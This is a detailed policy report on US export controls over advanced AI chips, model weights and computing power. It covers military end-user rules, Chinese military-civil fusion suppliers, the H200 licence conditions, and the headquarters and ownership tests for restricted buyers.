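# Which private actors export controls on advanced AI should bind, besides governments

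## Whom do arms embargoes and export controls bind?

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons and related services to a named country or group. The United Nations, a regional body such as the European Union, or a single state can impose one. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send a listed item to a foreign country or person, or to send any item to a listed user or for a listed use. Governments have long used both to keep weapons, and the goods that help to make them, away from adversaries. Since 2022 the United States has also used export controls to keep the specialised chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) out of China and a group of other countries.

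Governments write these rules, but private companies carry out most of the regulated activities. They design the chips, own the data centres, train the models and give technical advice, and many of their customers are also private companies. The law treats suppliers and end users differently. The supplier sends, sells, rents out or explains the controlled item, and the end user is whoever finally uses it. An embargo "on Libya" or chip controls "on China" legally bind the supplier, who must obtain the licence and faces the penalty for shipping without one. The end user appears in the rules mostly as someone whom others may not supply.

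The controls can therefore restrict a private company as a seller or as a buyer, and a rule may do one without the other. For example, a law that forbids sales only to a foreign army binds every private seller at home but leaves every private buyer abroad free to order what the army cannot.

### From the Security Council to the seller

The UN embargo on Libya shows how an international ban reaches individuals. The Security Council imposed it through *Resolution 1970 (2011)* on 26 February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's government was trying to crush an uprising, and created a committee to monitor it. Paragraph 9 obliges every member state to prevent the supply of arms to Libya from its territory, by its nationals, or on ships and aircraft under its flag. Besides weapons, the ban covers military vehicles, paramilitary equipment and spare parts, as well as technical assistance, training and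 financial help related to military activities. It also covers armed mercenaries, whether or not they come from the state's own territory. The resolution exempts non-lethal equipment meant solely for humanitarian or protective use if the committee approves it in advance.

Private actors do much of what is on that list, such as running training courses, lending money and recruiting fighters, but the duty in paragraph 9 falls on states. When mercenaries kept arriving, the Security Council deplored this in a second resolution the following month and called on member states to comply strictly with paragraph 9, but it did not address the recruiters. An arms dealer who broke the embargo could be held to account only by the courts of a country that had turned the resolution into domestic law. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, works in the same way for the trade in conventional weapons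 generally. Its parties are states, and each undertakes to run its own national control system.

In the United States, the State Department helps turn UN arms embargoes into domestic law. It keeps a list of countries to which Americans may not supply arms, and in July 2025 it updated the entries for Libya, Sudan and the Central African Republic after new UN decisions, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept. Refreshes Banned Arms Countries* (2025). An American exporter who ignores the entry for Libya breaks a US rule, and an American court can hear the case.

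The chain can also begin with national law, without a UN decision. No UN arms embargo covers China, which holds a veto in the Security Council. The American controls on AI chips rest on an act of Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the act as giving the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, and notes that it has no expiry date, unlike the statutes before it.

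The act's central section, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, requires the president to control the movement of items subject to American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". It also requires the president to control what US persons do, anywhere in the world, in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services (Congress added the word "security" in 2022). The law therefore covers a Malaysian reseller of American chips, and it covers an American engineer who goes to work for a foreign intelligence service, even if the engineer takes no goods abroad. It applies whatever form the deal takes, including purchase orders, voluntary decisions, joint ventures and arrangements between companies in the same group.

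The same section directs the president to seek the cooperation of other governments, so that their controls match the American ones. No treaty requires them to agree. A chip dealer in a country without such controls is subject only to American law, to the extent that it can reach him.

### Weapons rules and dual-use rules

Two sets of regulations apply American controls to individual suppliers. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other articles on a list of munitions, and military services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The main statutory basis for the EAR is the 2018 act, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The ITAR rest on an older statute, the Arms Export Control Act,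 and the U.S. Code requires the president to coordinate the two systems. Both regulate transfers by Americans and by foreigners, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2016). The two systems developed separately and sometimes use the same word in different senses.

Commercial AI chips and general-purpose models fall under the EAR, while a targeting system designed for an air force would normally fall under ITAR. A supplier has to determine which rules apply first, because the EAR do not cover items under another agency's exclusive control.

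The law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that the State Department applies a "policy of denial" to countries on the ITAR's embargo list, such as China, Russia, Afghanistan and Venezuela, and by default refuses applications for defence trade with them. The State Department revised the policy-of-denial provisions on 18 September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The EAR contain a matching list, Country Group D:5, titled "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries".

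The ITAR prevail when the two lists differ, as they did on Cambodia for about three months. The White House announced the end of the arms embargo on 26 October 2025, and the State Department changed the ITAR on 7 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) took Cambodia out of D:5 only on 4 February 2026. BIS conceded that the mismatch had confused exporters, in a passage that the law firm Thompson Hine quotes.

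As of December 2026 the D:5 list covers 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Being listed does not by itself end ordinary trade. American companies still sell many everyday goods to China without a licence, whereas Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under embargoes that cover nearly everything. The AI chip rules reuse this list, which was drawn up for weapons. BIS requires a licence before anyone supplies advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or in Macau, which BIS names separately.

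### What makes a licence necessary

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, in the text of April 2026, allows a person to go ahead with a transaction without a licence unless the EAR expressly require one. Under the Bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*, whether a licence is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

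To classify an item, the supplier looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers that contain them are under 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, which includes most ordinary consumer goods. The supplier is responsible for getting the classification right. He can ask BIS, which must answer, but if he makes a mistake, he still needs any licence that the correct number would have required.

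Whether an export needs a licence depends on its destination as well as the item. BIS publishes a chart of countries and reasons for control, and an X where the two meet means a licence is required. The destination rule treats a hospital and an army in the same country alike. In November 2026 BIS used it to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American parent.

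An export can need a licence because of its end user, even when the item and destination would not require one. The best-known instrument for this is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies, institutions and people and sets out which exports to them need a licence. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. This placed a duty on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to get a licence before sending finished chips to those companies or anyone acting for them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported. BIS can also issue a denial order, which takes away a person's export privileges and forbids others to deal with that person in the ways the order describes.

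The last of the four triggers is end use, or what the customer intends to do, such as build missiles or chemical weapons or support military intelligence in certain countries. Controls on end users and end uses apply to everything subject to the EAR, including goods that are not on any list. A workbench that could be exported to most of the world without a licence needs one if the seller knows it is going to a missile factory. Most licence exceptions do not apply in such cases.

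BIS adds a fifth fact to these four, conduct, which covers contracting, financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project or certain military-intelligence work. This rule can apply to a US person even if no item subject to the EAR moves. The U.S. Code extends the licence requirement to "other activities" of US persons that may support such projects, so the controls also cover people who sell only their skill.

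The trigger for an export control largely determines which private customers it restricts. A destination rule restricts every company in a country. An Entity List entry restricts one company and may not cover another with the same owners and a new name. An end-use rule restricts no company by name, and it works only as well as the supplier understands the customer.

The law therefore has to define what counts as a supplier's knowledge. The EAR's definition, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it out in a 2004 notice, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller gains nothing by deliberately not asking. Later commentary in Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, quotes the same phrase and notes similar language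 in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors have decades of practice in proving "high probability" under that act, and the commentary predicts that export enforcement will develop the same way.

In its guidance on the standard, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden use, user or place. The stock example is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. The supplier must clear up the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

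### When the customer becomes a supplier

The same company can be an end user and later a supplier, and American controls still apply after the first delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The term also covers disclosing controlled technology or source code to a person from a third country, even in an office conversation. The Bureau's *Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

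Suppose that a company in Singapore lawfully buys a server full of AI chips. Selling it to a buyer in Vietnam is a reexport, and selling it to another firm in Singapore is an in-country transfer. Switching it from weather forecasting to missile design is also an in-country transfer, even if the company keeps the server. In each case, American law requires the company to ask the same questions its supplier had to ask, and to get a licence if the answers require one.

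BIS can also regulate the customer through the terms of a licence. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for both the supplier and the recipient. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to American customers for use in the United States. The recipient must run strict checks on its own customers to stop forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. Breaking a licence condition violates the EAR.

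It is also illegal for anyone to finance, buy, store, use or forward an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen in connection with it. This prohibition covers banks, brokers and warehouses, and as worded it covers the end user too.

### The forms in which AI changes hands

Unlike a rifle, which has one obvious supplier, advanced AI can reach a foreign customer in several forms, each usually supplied by a different kind of company.

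| Form of supply | What the customer receives | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors, or servers built around them | Chip designers, foundries, server makers, resellers |
| Rented computing power | The use, over a network, of chips in someone else's data centre | Cloud providers and data centre operators |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that a trained model consists of | The developer, or anybody else who holds a copy |
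| Access to a model | Answers from a model that stays on the supplier's machines | Developers, and cloud platforms that host their models |
| Expertise | Advice, training, engineering or design work | Consultants, engineers, researchers, military contractors |

Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), of 29 September 2026, instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reproduced in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term and does not require agencies to rewrite older regulations. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in effect since 19 November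 2026, are therefore AI chips.

The EAR fit some of these forms better than others because they are built around items that are sent somewhere. A chip is plainly an item, and a file of model weights can be one too. In January 2025 BIS created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

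By contrast, no item is shipped when a customer rents computing power or queries a hosted model. For that reason, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large amounts of computing power supplied to companies from D:5 countries, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Expertise is harder still to regulate as an item. The item rules can apply if it includes controlled technology, but otherwise the law has to rely on the helper's nationality and the purpose of the help.

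Even the supplier can be hard to identify. In its January 2025 rule, BIS recognised that different parties may own a data centre, guard the building, own the machines, secure the network and use the computing power. The November 2026 rule deals with this by naming several possible parties. If a foreign data centre begins to sell large amounts of computing power to D:5 companies after its chips have arrived, the duty to get a licence falls on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

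## What slips through when only governments and armed forces are restricted?

The narrowest export control on advanced AI would ban supplies only to foreign armed forces and intelligence services. It has several advantages. The chip controls are meant to hold back a rival's military, but the large Chinese buyers of AI chips include a search engine company, an online retailer and a maker of electric cars. Suppliers who may still sell to these companies lose little business. Allies should also find such a rule easier to accept, since a government that would never agree to cut off Chinese hospitals may readily agree not to equip the Chinese army. Their support matters because, if they stay out of a broader control, their companies can take the orders that American companies have to refuse.

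Some of these points came up in the 43 relevant comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) received on its October 2022 chip controls. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls were too broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. Another commenter expected companies that could not follow the rules to give up lawful trade out of caution. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls putting American companies at a disadvantage, but it widened the controls in the same document.

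### The military end-user rules

The EAR already contained a rule limited to military uses and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, as of December 2024, requires a licence when a supplier knows that an item is going, wholly or partly, to a "military end use" or "military end user" of one of seven countries. For Russia and Belarus, this applies to any item subject to the EAR. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it applies only to items on a list attached to the rule. BIS reviews applications for China with a presumption of denial.

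A military end use means building an item into a weapon or other listed military article, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain one. Military end users include the armed services, the national guard, the national police and government intelligence bodies, as well as any person or entity whose activities are intended to support military end uses. This covers private companies that make parts for fighter aircraft, so the rule as written extends well beyond governments.

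BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but for customers inside the seven countries it is incomplete by design, so the seller has to work out whether an unlisted company meets the definition. For customers elsewhere, the list is complete. An unlisted Chinese defence supplier therefore counts as a military end user when it buys through its Chengdu office, but its Singapore subsidiary does not. A seller who knew that the Singapore order would go on to a weapons plant in China would still need a licence because of the end use.

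A second rule covers fewer users but more goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, in the text of February 2025, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the supplier knows that it is going to a military-intelligence user or use in China, Russia or certain other countries. It names bodies in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Unlike section 744.21, it does not define private supporters of these bodies as end users themselves.

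The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) strengthened the military end-use controls for China, Russia and Venezuela from June 2020. The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added the military-intelligence controls, carrying out an instruction in the 2018 act.

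### How a private buyer gets round them

The simplest way around these restrictions is for a company with no military ties to buy the goods and resell them to a company that has such ties. The reseller breaks American law by making this in-country transfer, but the original seller is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. The seller may have only an order form and a company website to go on. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, judge that verifying end use inside China is "structurally very difficult". Buyers can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide who receives them.

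A private firm can keep the chips in its own building, do the military's work there and deliver the result, so the army need not receive the chips at all. China encourages this under its military-civil fusion policy, which aims to open the defence sector to civilian companies and universities. *Harnessed Lightning*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the policy as helping China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), acquire off-the-shelf technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad.

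The best public evidence on these suppliers comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from CSET. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the AI contracts by comparing a keyword search of project titles with a language model's classifications, and a human settled the disagreements. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. They then looked up the ownership, age and location of the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parents' where the companies disclosed the connection.

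Of those 338 organisations, 243 reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Most were small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Among notices that gave a price, state-owned companies won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million, or about a quarter of the total, and research institutions $43.4 million. State groups and institutes with old military ties also held eleven of the top fifteen places.

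A rule covering only the armed forces and the state arms industry would thus have missed most of the repeat suppliers, though not most of the spending. Some of those suppliers do more than peripheral work. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

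The study covers only public notices and classifies companies by what they reported about themselves, so some "private" vendors almost certainly have state ties. Its definition of AI was broad enough to include drones, simulators and virtual reality, and its title keywords included "data" and "server". The priced contracts across the whole dataset totaled only $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. Award notices also don't reveal whose chips the winners used. The study can show that private firms work for the PLA on a large scale, but not how much American computing power reaches the PLA through them.

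Other research on the PLA's purchasing fits the pattern. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies were ahead of state-owned ones in supplying the PLA with tools based on models from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which included requests for decision-support systems and algorithms that fuse data from many sensors. Software of this kind can run on commercial servers, which exposes a weakness in section 744.21. Because the section defines military end use by reference to listed military articles, a company that writes planning software for a headquarters could argue that it isn't helping to build or run any such article.

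Restrictions on governments and armed forces can also miss laboratories, because a state-backed institute can work for the military and still present itself as civilian. Outside the seven universities traditionally closest to China's defence industry, McFaul and colleagues found 15 contracts at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven at Tsinghua University. They checked the 51 universities in their sample against the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of defence ties, which rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and omitted the other eight. One of the low-risk universities, East China Normal, had won five contracts, including one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned platforms so that they can navigate. An exporter who checked the tracker before selling servers to that university would have seen it rated low risk.

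Armed groups outside any state's control also slip through, because Section 744.21 starts from seven named countries and does not treat a militia elsewhere as a military end user. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, closed this gap for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prevent non-state actors from acquiring these weapons, and to keep export controls on related materials. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the duty applies even if no one has named the group. The EAR's end-use rules for these weapons also apply to private customers. But the resolution does not cover a militia that wants AI to pick out targets for ordinary drones. Only a broader control on the chips, or a separate listing of the group, would stop a sale to it.

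### From military users to whole countries

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on the buyer's identity for the most advanced chips and required a licence to send them to any customer in China. In 2023 it restated its view that developers use such chips to train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS held that China was seeking the chips for this purpose, to surpass the American military.

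On this reasoning, the danger comes from what the chip can do, whether an army or an online retailer orders it. The change also made the rule easier for sellers to follow. Section 744.21 requires a seller to find out what a Chinese company does for the PLA, while a country rule requires the seller to know only the chip's performance and destination, both of which can be looked up. However, a country rule also means that every civilian customer in the country needs a licence, with a presumption of denial.

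A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to a larger group of countries and, through the headquarters test, to companies elsewhere. It also added five red flags, and most of these changes took effect on 17 November 2023. China's military modernisation remained the stated reason, although many of the added countries were far from China. Buyers can get around a country rule by purchasing through third countries, much as armed forces can get around a military rule by purchasing through civilian companies.

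Commenters had asked BIS for longer notice of new rules. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, but Tang and Tran put it at about six times the power of the H20, previously the strongest chip Chinese firms could legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (the EAR's measure of computing power)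 below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, both qualify.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial. As the applicant, the exporter must certify that it meets the conditions. Some concern its own business, but for others the exporter relies on the Chinese recipient.

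| Condition | Who provides the assurance | What the exporter can check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stays below the performance ceilings | The exporter, and an independent American laboratory that tests samples before shipment | Everything |
| Sales to China delay no American order and take no factory capacity from American customers | The exporter, with supporting data | Its own orders fully, the world's chip factories less well |
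| China and Macau together receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have received in the same product | The exporter | Everything, from its sales records |
| No military, military-intelligence or weapons user receives the chips or uses them remotely | The exporter, relying on the recipient | Names against lists, and little beyond that |
| The recipient screens its customers and guards its site | The recipient, in a description that the exporter passes to BIS | The description, but hardly the daily practice |
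| BIS receives the names of intended remote users from China and seven other places | The recipient, through the exporter | Whether the named users are on a list, but not whether names are missing |
| A recipient that rents out computing power does not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The recipient, through the exporter | Almost nothing after delivery |

The outside laboratory may not have a stake in the deal, which makes its certificate credible, but the certificate covers only the chip, and no comparable outsider inspects the buyer. BIS has committed to routinely confirming the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, and it could refuse further licences to a buyer who cheated, but it has few ways to detect cheating inside China. Tang and Tran expect the conditions to remain hard to audit and enforce once the chips have arrived.

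The January policy brings back much of the old military-only test for this class of chip, with more paperwork. Its conditions on quantity, unlike section 744.21, limit how much computing power China gains even if every buyer lies.

In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 act to release the subsequent licences, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent received permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of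 companies it links to the Chinese military.

Only Tencent was on that list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the list, and put them back in June (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, 2026). The list is not a general export ban, and being on it does not prove that a company used chips for military purposes (HeadTopics, *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former American official, nonetheless found it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for such companies, and doubted that Commerce had reviewed the risks seriously. Commerce pointed to the security requirements in the January rule. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports both positions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports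 to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

### Civilian users and Chinese substitutes

Defenders of the H200 sales object to country-wide controls. They say the controls deprive harmless civilian users of chips and hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, whose products no American rule can restrict. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had long argued the second point. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a related case for the January rule. The bureau's announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) quoted him as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

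According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the first H200s reached customers there. Washington's reopening of sales did not reverse this, because Beijing held back the H200s. Tang and Tran cite reports that the Chinese authorities approved some imports only if buyers also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

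The controls are probably not the only cause of a policy that Beijing pursued even when it could buy chips. They may still have strengthened Beijing's resolve, and nobody can observe how Chinese industry would have developed without them. In the short run, Chinese factories could not make up the shortfall. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that the January rule would allow sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

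The lost sales were modest while Nvidia was still selling H200-generation chips to China. It sold $2.4 billion of them there under licence in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data centre revenue according to Business Today. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reported Nvidia's announcement on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, for which it gave no reason. The investment bank Jefferies forecast much larger losses, saying that month's restrictions on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. These figures cover only one seller's losses, and leave out what a Chinese hospital or university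 loses when it cannot get a faster computer.

McFaul and colleagues want the US government to assess Chinese institutions one by one. They warn that blanket restrictions could break up useful research partnerships, and that acting without allies could harm American companies. Bresnick, in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, saw momentum in Washington "toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". Case-by-case assessment requires officials to keep up with companies that appear quickly. Of the private vendors in the CSET sample, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017.

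## When is a private company restricted because of its home country or owners?

A government that restricts exports to a country must decide which companies count as belonging to it. A company's address is the simplest criterion but the easiest to evade, because a Chinese company that cannot import chips into Shanghai can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and order them from there. American rules therefore also consider where a customer is headquartered and who owns it, and the AI developer Anthropic has adopted a similar limit.

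Five tests are in use or on the books. A company may face restrictions if it is in an embargoed country, if its headquarters are there, or if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters there. It may also face them if companies on an American restricted list own at least half of it, or if someone from an embargoed country owns any share of it.

### Three firms and five tests

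Suppose a company in Beijing wholly owns a firm in Singapore, which owns 40 per cent of a firm in Malaysia. Each of the three wants to buy a server full of advanced AI chips.

| Test | Beijing company | Singapore firm | Malaysian firm | Effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in an embargoed country | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Seller needs a licence |
| Headquarters there | Covered | Not covered if its managers run it from Singapore | Not covered | Seller needs a licence |
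| Ultimate parent's headquarters there | Covered | Covered | Unsettled | Seller needs a licence |
| Listed companies own at least half | Covered only if BIS has listed it | Covered if the Beijing company is listed | Not covered | None, because BIS has suspended the rule |
| Any share owned from there | Covered | Covered | Covered | Seller must investigate |

The destination rule that BIS introduced for Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026 already covers chips for the other two firms, and it would also cover chips for a Malaysian firm with no Chinese owner. If the two firms did business in Japan, where no such rule applies, only the headquarters and ownership tests could bring them under the chip controls.

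The headquarters test covers the Beijing company's branch office in Tokyo because the branch is part of a company run from Beijing. The Singapore firm is a separate company with its managers in Singapore, so the headquarters test alone would miss it. BIS therefore combined the headquarters test with the parent test in its 2023 chip rules, one of several measures against circumvention that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe.

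The Malaysian firm is hard to classify. If one Malaysian family holds the other 60 per cent, the family controls the firm, and its ultimate parent is presumably not in Beijing. If thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, the 40 per cent stake may be enough to control it. Exporters have asked since 2023 whether a company can have several ultimate parents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, and BIS has not answered. Its 2026 guidance refers at one point to entities with "ultimate parent companies", which the law firm thinks prolongs the debate, though the plural may only match "entities".

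The half-ownership test depends on whether a firm's owners are on a restricted list, whatever their nationality. If BIS has not listed the Beijing company, the test covers none of the three firms. If BIS has listed it, the test covers the Singapore firm but not the Malaysian one, because a 40 per cent stake is less than half. If a second listed company owned another 10 per cent of the Malaysian firm, the test would cover that firm too, because listed companies' stakes are added together. A firm covered by the test is then treated like a listed owner, so its full stake in another firm counts. In an example from BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of a third company, which owns half of a fourth. The test covers the fourth company, although the listed companies' combined interest in it is only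 a quarter.

No American rule forbids a chip sale merely because someone in China owns a few shares in the buyer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A company checking the Malaysian firm would have to identify its 40 per cent owner.

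The tests also differ in the goods they cover. The headquarters and parent tests apply to advanced chips and the computers built around them, so the Singapore firm can still buy ordinary office equipment from an American supplier. An Entity List entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, including such equipment.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026, confirms that the headquarters and parent tests apply to advanced chips even if the customer itself is outside the D:5 countries and Macau. The typical case is a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company.

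The requirement was two and a half years old by then, but BIS had created doubt about it by moving it within the EAR. BIS first put it in section 744.23. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6 for the most powerful chips, making it part of a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. An exporter could then reason that the parent test for those chips had lapsed along with the worldwide requirement. The doubt concerned only the most powerful chips because, as Baker McKenzie point out, the test for somewhat weaker chips had stayed in section 744.23.

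BIS rejected that reasoning. It said that because the parent test predated the Diffusion Rule, its promise of non-enforcement applied only to customers with neither headquarters nor an ultimate parent in the listed countries. It confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement.

Formally, the guidance restated existing law. It amended no regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes it as closing an ambiguity while confirming a requirement that had remained in full force. The requirement's formal basis was even stronger because BIS did not remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations until November 2026. Baker McKenzie also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had just found that BIS had never completed the notifications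 to Congress needed to put its non-enforcement policy into effect.

Exporters had nonetheless spent a year without a clear answer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, including parts that had only codified earlier guidance. BIS seems to have recognised the problem, and told "bona fide operators" of data centres that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing such chips. Without this assurance, an operator that knew its chips had arrived without a required licence could have broken the EAR just by running them. BIS did not define a bona fide operator. It also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so it did not declare the past year's shipments lawful.

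Nobody has published a reliable count of those shipments. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the best American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors, might have been going to Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, in unknown numbers. Press reports cited "hundreds of thousands" of chips, but Best AI Tools' *US moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) traces that figure to one unnamed person in the chip industry, which is weak evidence for so large a number. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, thought Chinese companies had probably been buying Blackwell chips in large numbers.

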